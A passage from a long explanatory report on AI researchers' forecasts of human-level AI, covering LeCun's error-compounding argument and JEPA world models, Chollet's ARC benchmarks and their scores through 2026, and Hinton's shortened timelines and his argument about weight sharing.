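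LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Meta AI, Open Source, Limits of LLMs, AGI*). Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) called Fridman's suggestion a completely reasonable rebuttal.

### What happens when a model can repair its mistakes

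The third assumption matters most. Suppose a model goes off track with probability *e* at each token, but while it is off track it notices and returns with probability *r* at each token. Over a long answer, the chance that it is on track at any given moment settles at

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01, so that a typical mistake lasts 100 tokens, the result is 91% at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. LeCun's formula gives 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% at 10,000.

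Outside checks help even more. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that a verifier such as Lean lets the model retry any step that is wrong. If each attempt at a step is right 90% of the time, a 100-step proof comes out entirely right about once in 38,000 attempts without a checker. With a checker and up to five independent tries per step, it comes out right 99.9% of the time. This is probably a large part of why reasoning models gained most on work that a computer can check.

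Some errors can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and others go unnoticed. If 1% of errors are of these kinds, a model with *e* = 0.001 has a 90% chance of avoiding all of them over 10,000 tokens, but only a 0.0045% chance over a million. The chance of success therefore still falls exponentially with length, as LeCun argued, but the decay comes from unrepaired errors, which people make too. Whether a system can do a month of work depends on how rare these errors become, which the formula can't predict.

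Nor is writing one token at a time the source of the trouble. The chain rule of probability says that any distribution over whole texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

An autoregressive model could therefore, in principle, produce only correct answers. Real models give some wrong answers because training teaches them the probabilities imperfectly.

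In one version of the argument, the necessary training was impossible because it would take a collection of model mistakes and human corrections many times the size of the internet. Reinforcement learning was a less laborious substitute. The model makes its own mistakes and an automatic check marks them, so nobody has to write out corrections.

### How models did on longer tasks

ChatGPT lost track of chess games, which at first seemed to illustrate LeCun's point. But *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* reports that GPT-4 kept making legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5. METR's 50% time horizon grew at least about 240-fold between GPT-4 and the best models of 2026. If tokens grow in proportion to task length and errors behave as LeCun assumed, the error rate per token must have fallen by the same factor in three years.

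LeCun can say that this is consistent with his formula, because he always allowed for a smaller *e*. But then the formula alone doesn't justify calling the models "doomed", which implies that they can't reach useful lengths when they already have.

According to notes by bitdribble (2023), in *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*, LeCun said in May 2023 that adding a planner or a chain of thought to a language model could solve the problem. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, so if the notes are accurate, developers took one of the routes he had suggested. He could have said so, but in September 2025, nine months after o1, he still called autoregressive models "doomed" in his slides for a New York University seminar, and wrote that they couldn't be made factual or controllable, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

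### What he wants to build instead

LeCun has been consistent about the remedy since at least 2022. He wants machines to learn a world model, which Brown University (2026) quotes him defining as a system that takes the current state of the world and an action you imagine taking, and predicts the next state. In the 2022 interview he explained how a machine would plan with one:

1. Estimate the current state from cameras or other sensors.
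2. Imagine a sequence of actions and use the model to predict where they lead.
3. Score the predicted outcome against the goal, and adjust the actions until the score is as good as possible.
4. Take the first action, look at what happened, and plan again.

NASA engineers calculate rocket trajectories in much the same way, but they write the equations of motion by hand. Nobody can write equations for everything that happens in a kitchen, so LeCun wants the machine to learn how things behave by watching video and by acting.

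The method that worked for language doesn't carry over easily. A language model can give a score to every word in a vocabulary of about 100,000, whereas a video clip has endless possible continuations that differ in details nobody cares about, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. LeCun's answer is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022. An encoder turns each observation into a summary *s*, and a predictor learns to guess the next summary from the current one and an action *a*. Training reduces the error

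$$\lVert \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Because the network predicts summaries instead of pixels, it can ignore details such as leaves. But it can also reach zero error by giving every observation the same summary, which is useless to a robot. Researchers call this collapse and add terms to the training objective to prevent it. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls JEPA systems "notoriously fragile" to build.

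When a world model predicts 100 steps ahead by feeding each prediction into the next, small mistakes add up, just as LeCun says they do in language models. His planner limits this by observing the real world after every action and planning again. A coding agent does much the same thing when it runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the bug.

### His company and its results so far

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. In a Le Monde interview cited in CNIL's *From language models to world models*, he described its aim as the third revolution in AI, after deep learning and chatbots. The company raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would start with fundamental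 research and wouldn't have a product in three months.

AMI Labs' launch statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), repeats LeCun's argument that generative methods suit language but not noisy sensor data. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* describes a softer tone around the company, with world models now presented as a complement to language models. In July 2026, however, Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* reported that LeCun still considered language models a dead end.

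The programme already had a promising result from his time at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses V-JEPA 2, from June 2025. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in two laboratories it had no data from. Meta reported a success rate of 65% to 80% for unfamiliar objects. That is impressive for so little robot data, but far too low for household use.

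Progress since then has been real but narrow. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from LeCun's circle gave theoretical support to JEPA's training target, while also showing that current models were still brittle. In October, French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) described several new papers:

- H-JEPA stacks world models so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes it subgoals. Its authors, LeCun among them, say that three levels raised success on a simulated maze task from 18% to 73%. This directly addresses the build-up of errors over long plans.
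- RoboJEPA scales the predictor to 8 billion parameters across several kinds of robot. The researchers claim that planning improves predictably with computing power.
- Other papers apply the approach to financial data and self-driving cars.

No independent group had replicated the maze or scaling results when French Tech Journal published its article, and a simulated maze is very different from a real kitchen. Outsiders also have trouble judging the company as a whole. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, lists AMI among the developers that disclose little, although the H-JEPA team did publish its code a few weeks later.

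### His dates for human-level AI

LeCun rarely gives a year for human-level AI. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he avoids the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. His "human-level AI" includes physical common sense, so it is a higher bar than AI that can do most office jobs. The statements below come from the two Fridman interviews, a CNBC article, a post on X, remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, which covers AMI's launch.

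| When | What he said | Scope and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022, Lex Fridman Podcast | Learning world models is the big challenge "for the next decade" | No date for human-level AI |
| December 2023, CNBC | Decades, in CNBC's paraphrase | For current systems to gain common sense and something like sentience |
| March 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast | At least a decade, probably much more | World models, memory and planning all have to work together |
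| October 2024, X | Several years, if not a decade | Could take much longer; not in the next year or two |
| January 2025, Davos | Three to five years | For a new kind of AI to displace language models, not for human-level AI |
| March 2026, The News International | No date | Not even for AMI's first world model |

LeCun's timeline shortened in 2024, from at least a decade to possibly less, but his objection to language models stayed the same. How much he changed his mind is unclear, because both times he gave ranges without probabilities and allowed that it could take much longer. In the October post he observed that his estimate didn't conflict with that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written of "a few thousand days" until superintelligence. The two still disagreed completely about how to get there.

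His dates depend on new architectures working, so better language models give him little reason to revise them. He grants that the models are getting very good at writing code and will become more useful, but told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He doesn't seem to have publicly considered whether AI that writes good code could speed up his own research, which would be a reason to shorten his dates even on his own view.

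### Where he has the better of the argument

The strongest part of LeCun's case is about animals and robots. In *World Models*, his slides for a lecture at Brown, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. NDTV (2026) reported that he used the driving comparison again in November 2026, when Elon Musk took a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of superintelligence.

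LeCun's argument relies on the 17 years of learning that come before a teenager's first driving lesson, though critics usually raise those years as an objection. The teenager spent them learning how objects move, mostly without instruction, and then needed only a few hours to apply that knowledge to a car. It is unclear how much of the knowledge comes from experience and how much from evolution. LeCun thinks that even cats learn it from experience, and if he is wrong about that, machines may need more help than video can give them.

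The numbers he uses to support the point are less convincing. In the 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he put a language model's training text at about $2\times10^{13}$ bytes. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes per second, has received about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is already condensed, so bytes are a poor measure of what either could learn. Blind children also reach human-level intelligence. LeCun says they use touch instead, but touch carries far less data than sight, which suggests that the volume of data isn't essential.

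LeCun's comparison with cats has a similar weakness. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes his estimate that a cat has 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections, close to the 1.76 trillion parameters GPT-4 was rumoured to have. If size were all that mattered, GPT-4 should have understood the physical world as well as a cat does. The comparison suggests that size is a poor guide to which abilities a network will have. But since cats can't write programs and a parameter isn't equivalent to a synapse, it doesn't show that language models can't gain the abilities they lack.

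The best test of LeCun's view would be a robot that cleared the table in an unfamiliar house after a few hours of practice. Even that might not settle the question, because its builders might have started with a language model and then trained it on video and robot actions. LeCun could fairly say that this training had given it a world model, while the builders could fairly say that a language model had learned to do housework.

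## François Chollet and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, the French engineer who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, also doubted that bigger language models would lead to AGI. Unlike LeCun, he had a scored test, a set of puzzles he published in 2019 that most people find easy. Language models failed nearly all of them for five years. When the scores rose, he moved his AGI forecast earlier. People still disagree about whether the results proved him right.

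### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that beats every chess player may be unable to learn draughts. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills from a little experience. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he has compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

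The paper includes a formula. Without its weights and probabilities, it is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{T=1}^{N}\frac{D_T}{P_T+E_T}$$

For each task *T*, *D* is how much the task differs from what the system has seen before, *P* is the relevant knowledge its designers built in, and *E* is the experience the system needed to learn the task. Suppose two programs reach the same level at a new card game. Both started with 2 units of relevant knowledge, but one needed 3 units of experience and the other needed 98. The first scores 20 times as high (1/5 against 1/100).

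Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, so Chollet built a test meant to hold them steady, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1). The puzzles require only knowledge that he thought people are born with or acquire very early, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry.

### One puzzle, step by step

As Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. Some hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets one more input grid and has to produce the output. Here is an invented example in the same style, with rows counted from the top:

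1. A red cell is in row 1, and a grey bar fills row 6. In the output, the red cell is in row 5, directly above the bar.
2. A blue cell is in row 2, and the grey bar fills row 4. In the output, the blue cell is in row 3.
3. A red cell is in row 1 and a blue cell in row 3 of the same column, with the grey bar in row 6. In the output, blue is in row 5 and red is in row 4.

After the first pair, the rule could be "move down four cells" or "move to row 5". The second pair rules out both, since the blue cell moved down one row and stopped in row 3. The third shows that cells pile up in order and keep their colours. So the rule is that coloured cells fall until something stops them. If the test grid has green in row 1, yellow in row 2 and red in row 6 of one column, above a grey bar in row 8, then red goes to row 7, yellow to row 6 and green to row 5, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

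Memorised answers don't help, because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle and ARC's organisers keep some puzzles unpublished. But a developer can still train a system on thousands of similar puzzles. Cognizant trained a network of only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after a little over four hours on one chip. A network that small, trained only on puzzles, is not generally intelligent. *ARC-AGI-1* therefore measures something narrower than Chollet's 2019 paper claimed, at least for systems built specially for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of Chollet's definition of intelligence, arguing that it may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

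*PotARCin* (2026) suggests a sharper check, testing whether a solver can apply the rule it inferred to closely related cases. In the example above, someone who understood the falling cells could also solve a grid with the bar on the left and cells that fall sideways, once told which way is down. A solver that had found a shortcut to the right output might not.

### What Chollet said in June 2024

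In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million for open-source solutions to the puzzles. According to The Decoder, Chollet said at the launch that systems like GPT-4o memorise millions of patterns from human data and apply them to new inputs, and that this approach fails as soon as a problem contains any novelty.

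He discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month. Patel asked several times why the best language model wouldn't master ARC within a year. Chollet called that an empirical question but doubted that language models and scale alone would be enough. He said such methods had reached a plateau. He wanted systems that search for a short program that fits the examples, with a neural network guiding the search. He put AGI about ten years away.

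He also told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and language models had drawn attention away from other research. The remark predates every result that changed his mind, although TechRadar reprinted it more than two years later in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). OpenAI produced the first of those results six months after the interview, which counts against the idea that its work had mainly been a detour.

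Within days of the launch Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried something close to Chollet's recipe. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and chose among them by running them on the examples. This solved 50% of a public set of puzzles, while GPT-4o answering directly got 5% on ARC Prize's own set. Believers in language models and believers in program search could both claim this result. If GPT-4o writes the correct program only once in 10,000 attempts, 8,000 attempts will include a correct one with probability

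$$1-(1-0.0001)^{8000} \approx 55\%$$

So the model could already express the rule, but it did this so rarely that only a search with a reliable check could find it.

### o3 and the cost of its score

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for a preview of o3, the reasoning model that followed o1. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to a company's servers to test a model. With about 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024.

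The first run made six attempts at each puzzle and cost about $26 a puzzle. The second made 1,024 attempts at each and cost about $4,560 a puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5. The o3 costs are rough because ARC Prize had no retail price for the model and multiplied the number of tokens by the price of other models. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison gave the cost of the six-attempt run on 400 public puzzles as $6,677. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for the same run.

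OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize hadn't tested a version that wasn't trained on them, so it couldn't tell how much of the score came from it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

Chollet still called o3's result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. He did not think o3 was AGI, since it failed some very easy puzzles.

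### Did o3 prove him right or wrong?

One reading is that Chollet was wrong, because he had said language models couldn't adapt to new problems, and a reasoning model is a language model with extra training. The other is that he was right, because o3 searches for a solution while it runs, and he had said language models lacked this ability.

Chollet took the second view and concluded that "architecture is everything". He describes an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs. Given a prompt, the model fetches one and applies it, which works for familiar problems. A new problem requires combining old programs into a new one. In his account, o3 does this by searching through possible chains of thought, probably with a second model judging which are promising. The chain o3 settles on is the new program.

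He admitted that the details were speculation, and the token counts fit a simpler explanation at least as well: the model could have written each attempt as one long chain of thought. The first run used 33.5 million tokens for 600 attempts, or about 56,000 per attempt. The second used 5.7 billion for 102,400 attempts, again about 56,000 each. The second run therefore made more attempts, not longer ones, and scored only 12 points higher. Most of the rise from GPT-4o's 5% had already come with six attempts per puzzle. This doesn't rule out a hidden search inside each attempt. But if there was none, the architecture in the usual sense, a network that predicts the next token, had not changed, only its training and the amount of thinking before an answer.

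Chollet listed two ways in which o3 differed from what he had recommended. Its programs were in ordinary language, so it couldn't run them to check whether they worked. He also thought it depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled. This second limitation soon turned out not to be general. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without human-written chains of thought.

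Chollet's claim about scale has held up better. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by training a larger model on more text, scored 0% on the next version of ARC, according to The Decoder. In the abstract for a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he still wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

He was therefore right if "language model" in June 2024 meant a model that has only learned to predict text and answers at once, as Greenblatt's result also suggests, but wrong if it meant a neural network that writes one token after another. His wording in 2024 mostly targeted scale, so the narrower meaning is fairer to him. But he had also expected the missing ability to require a different kind of system, and within six months a language-model company added it through further training. This mistake matters more for a timeline, because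 a missing ability delays AGI only if it is hard to add.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, still favours the view that frontier systems are hybrids. On the page for its October 23, 2026 research summit, it describes them as increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a hybrid, as with Marcus's neurosymbolic AI.

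### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same grid format as the first version, but its puzzles require solvers to combine several ideas in ways they haven't seen. Chollet had said it might cut o3's score to under 30%, while a smart person would get over 95%. The released o3 scored 1–2%. ARC Prize also tested o3 at its highest effort, but it answered only 15 of 120 puzzles, too few to be representative.

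The best entry in the 2025 contest, from a team called NVARC, scored 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The team generated large numbers of artificial puzzles for training and let the model keep learning during the test. In February 2026, less than a year after the benchmark's release, Google reported 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a series of moves. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which is closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) argues that the definition is supported by differences in cost, which can be more than a thousandfold between systems with similar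 accuracy on ARC. But the definition concerns experience and built-in knowledge, and a system that learns from very few examples can still use a lot of electricity.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched on March 25, 2026, frontier models scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within months, when ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* recorded a score of 1.5% around the start of June, at a cost of more than $10,000 for 55 games.

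| When | System | Test | Score | Cost or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | Direct answers |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | Direct answers |
| June 2024 | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's search | ARC-AGI-1, public set | 50% | About 8,000 programs per puzzle |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | About $26 per puzzle |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $4,560 per puzzle |
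| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0% | Direct answers |
| 2025 | Released o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1–2% | Reasoning model |
| 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private set | 24.03% | Contest entry |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | Google's report |
| March 2026 | Best frontier model | ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% | At launch |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5% | Over $10,000 for the set |
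| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard harness, $26,098 for the set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness, $18,817 for the set |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it carries over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

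OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while its earlier 7.8% was on the semi-private ones. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted settings that weren't developed for ARC and are available to all users of a company's programming interface, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost.

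ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score at every level of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two well-known scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the "max" setting, the gap is 36 points, and nearly all of it must come from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The comparable rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

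Someone who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also play badly. The people ARC Prize tested kept their memories, so the Provider Adapter is probably better for comparing Astra with a person, and the Standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions too. That is a reasonable requirement for a system that can do whatever people can, though those conditions test note-taking as well as learning.

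With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated each level's median only from those who finished it. Before launch, it expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize now says this is true of brute-force methods, but that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as people once it understands how a game works. The model is still more expensive. If the test set still had 55 games, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $18 for a person who completed one.

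In a third setup, Astra could run code in a sandbox, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, then wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. In 2024 Chollet had said that lacking this kind of contact with reality was a weakness of o3. ARC Prize notes that the result reflects the model and its tools together, since the human players had no code interpreter.

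### His dates for AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as an AI system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as people do. This is stricter than requiring a system to do most remote jobs, because a system that learned to do each job well from a million examples would not qualify.

- June 2024: about ten years, so around 2034
- August 2025: about five years, so around 2030
- Early 2026: the early 2030s
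- September 2026: earlier than before, with no new year reported

Chollet told Patel that he revised his forecast in 2025 because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems while running. Their inability to do this had been his main reason for thinking that the field was stuck. His forecast date moved about four years earlier in 14 months. The reason he gave is specific enough to check, and it matches what he wrote about o3 at the time. His early 2026 forecast is roughly the same as the one from August, or slightly later.

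The most recent change is less well documented. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article based on a report in The Decoder, reports that Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward and said progress had been twice as fast as he expected. If he meant progress towards AGI as a whole, halving the time from 2026 to 2032 would give a forecast of 2029. But he may have meant only progress on ARC-AGI-3, where scores had risen from below 1% to 62.7% in under six months.

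He never attached a probability to any of these dates, so they are only approximate medians, but the direction of his revisions is clear. In the spring he said a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be a sign of real progress, and when scores did rise rapidly he shortened his timeline, as he had said he would.

### Were the later versions moving the goalposts?

The dates of Chollet's work suggest that he wasn't moving the goalposts, even though he published ARC-AGI-2 just after o3 beat ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 just after models had mastered ARC-AGI-2. According to the December 2024 post, ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022, when language models scored close to zero on the first version, and work on the third had already started. According to the same post, the time to stop is when AGI has arrived, meaning that nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for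 AI. Most importantly, Chollet admitted that o3's pass counted as evidence and changed his forecast date for AGI.

Chollet also changed his account of what passing ARC shows, with less acknowledgement. In his 2019 paper he wrote that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allow fair comparisons between AI and people. When the prize launched, its organisers said that a solution would open up a new kind of programming, in which programs generalise perfectly and reliably. In January 2025, a few weeks after the o3 result, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, and that passing it showed only that a system had more than zero. He had said many times before o3 that ARC wasn't an acid test for AGI, so he didn't invent the later description to explain away the result. But it is a much weaker claim than the one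 he made in 2019, and the small Cognizant model suggests that even this may be too strong.

His stopping rule also has a weakness, because someone who searches hard enough may always find a few tasks that confuse a machine, as with Marcus's offers to find errors in any new model. ARC handles this better, because people take the same tests and the scores cover whole sets of hidden tasks instead of a few chosen failures. How long each version lasted is also informative. The first lasted about five years, the second about 11 months, and the third a little over five months if the Provider Adapter score counts.

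ARC Prize says it is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and open-ended innovation in the next generation of the test. It also notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world. Few of the 500 people who tested those games could improve an AI system or invent something new on request. If ARC-AGI-4 requires that, it will no longer be easy for ordinary people, and Chollet would have to say whether his stopping rule has been met or he has replaced it.

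## Hinton, Bengio and other pioneers who shortened their timelines

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter all shortened their timelines in the first half of 2023, within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Chollet had shortened his when scores rose on a test he had designed, but these three had no such test and went mostly by what they saw the models do. Paul Christiano, a younger researcher who had published explicit probabilities for years, made his sharpest change in the autumn of 2026.

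### Hinton's estimates since 2023

Hinton is a computer scientist who in the 1980s helped popularise backpropagation, now the standard way of training neural networks. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the network's error, so that a computer can adjust all the connections at once. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun and won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

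When he left Google in May 2023, Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The same week he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". The older figure is his own recollection, and he had given a slightly different one in March, when he told CBS that until recently he expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. The upper end of his new range, 20 years, is no higher than the lower end of either earlier range.

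His later statements, with the years they imply:

- May 2023: 5 to 20 years, so 2028 to 2043
- August 2025: 5 to 20 years again, as "a reasonable bet", so 2030 to 2045
- November 2026: it "might happen within 10 years", so by 2036, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026)

Repeating the same range two years later moves its dates back by two years, which is about what one expects when the event hasn't happened yet. The middle of the 2023 range was late 2035, and the 2026 remark implies nearly the same date. Hinton seems to have made one large revision and then kept roughly the same estimate, unless he meant ten years as an outer limit.

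Two of Hinton's other numbers are often confused with his timeline. Common Dreams reports his warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, which is a deadline for legislation. He also puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has called such a figure "not grounded on science", and Hinton does present his as a judgment rather than a calculation. The estimate has no date attached, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI in 2060.

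### How identical copies share what they learn

For much of his career, Hinton assumed that neural networks would improve as they became more like brains. As late as December 2022, he published the forward-forward algorithm, a learning method meant to be closer to what real neurons could do. A few months later, he suspected that digital computers running backpropagation already learned better than brains. He had two reasons, the first of which concerned copying.

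A network's knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Two computers with the same weights behave identically, so a company can train many copies at once:

1. Load the same weights *w* onto *n* machines.
2. Give each machine different text. Machine *i* uses backpropagation to calculate $g_i$, the direction in which each weight should change.
3. Average the results and apply the same change everywhere:

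$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has learned something from everything the others read. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it.

Brains can't do this because no two have the same wiring. The strength of a connection in one person's brain would mean nothing in another's, so people have to pass on knowledge in words, and Hinton puts a typical sentence at about 100 bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights exchanges as many bits in one round as 160 billion such sentences contain. That comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those bits carry very little about what a copy has just learned, while a person chooses a sentence because it is useful.

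Ten thousand copies also don't learn 10,000 times as fast. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), found that two simple formulas describe the trade-off fairly well. If the copies together read *B* examples between exchanges, the number of steps *S* and the total number of examples *E* needed to reach a given skill are roughly

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B^*}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B^*}\right)$$

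where $B^*$ is a critical size that depends on the task. Going from $B^*$ examples per step to ten times as many cuts the steps from $2S_{\min}$ to $1.1S_{\min}$. Training gets 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much data. The critical size is larger for harder tasks, so there is still a lot to gain from copies where the task is complex.

### Knowledge per connection

Hinton's second reason was that language models seemed to store more knowledge than a brain does, in far fewer connections. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. He estimated that the largest language models of 2023 had at most a trillion, but that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

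The numbers also support a more modest reading, that backpropagation is good at fitting an enormous amount of experience into relatively few connections, while the brain is good at learning a lot from a little experience. A person lives for about two billion seconds, so the brain has some 50,000 connections for each second of experience. A model with a trillion weights trained on ten trillion tokens has ten tokens for every weight. Backpropagation can therefore learn more than the brain per connection even if it learns less per example, and LeCun's comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is about learning per example.

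Hinton replied that people look like magically fast learners only because critics compare them with untrained networks, whereas a trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. This is true, but this learning doesn't change the model's weights, so other copies never receive it unless the developer trains on it later. The model therefore can't learn quickly from a prompt and share what it learned with other copies at the same time.

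### What the argument implies about dates

Weight sharing can't by itself explain why Hinton changed his mind in 2023. In 2012, a year before he joined Google, the company's engineers had already described training many copies of a network in parallel. If weight sharing implied that AI would overtake people within 20 years, it already implied that in 2012.

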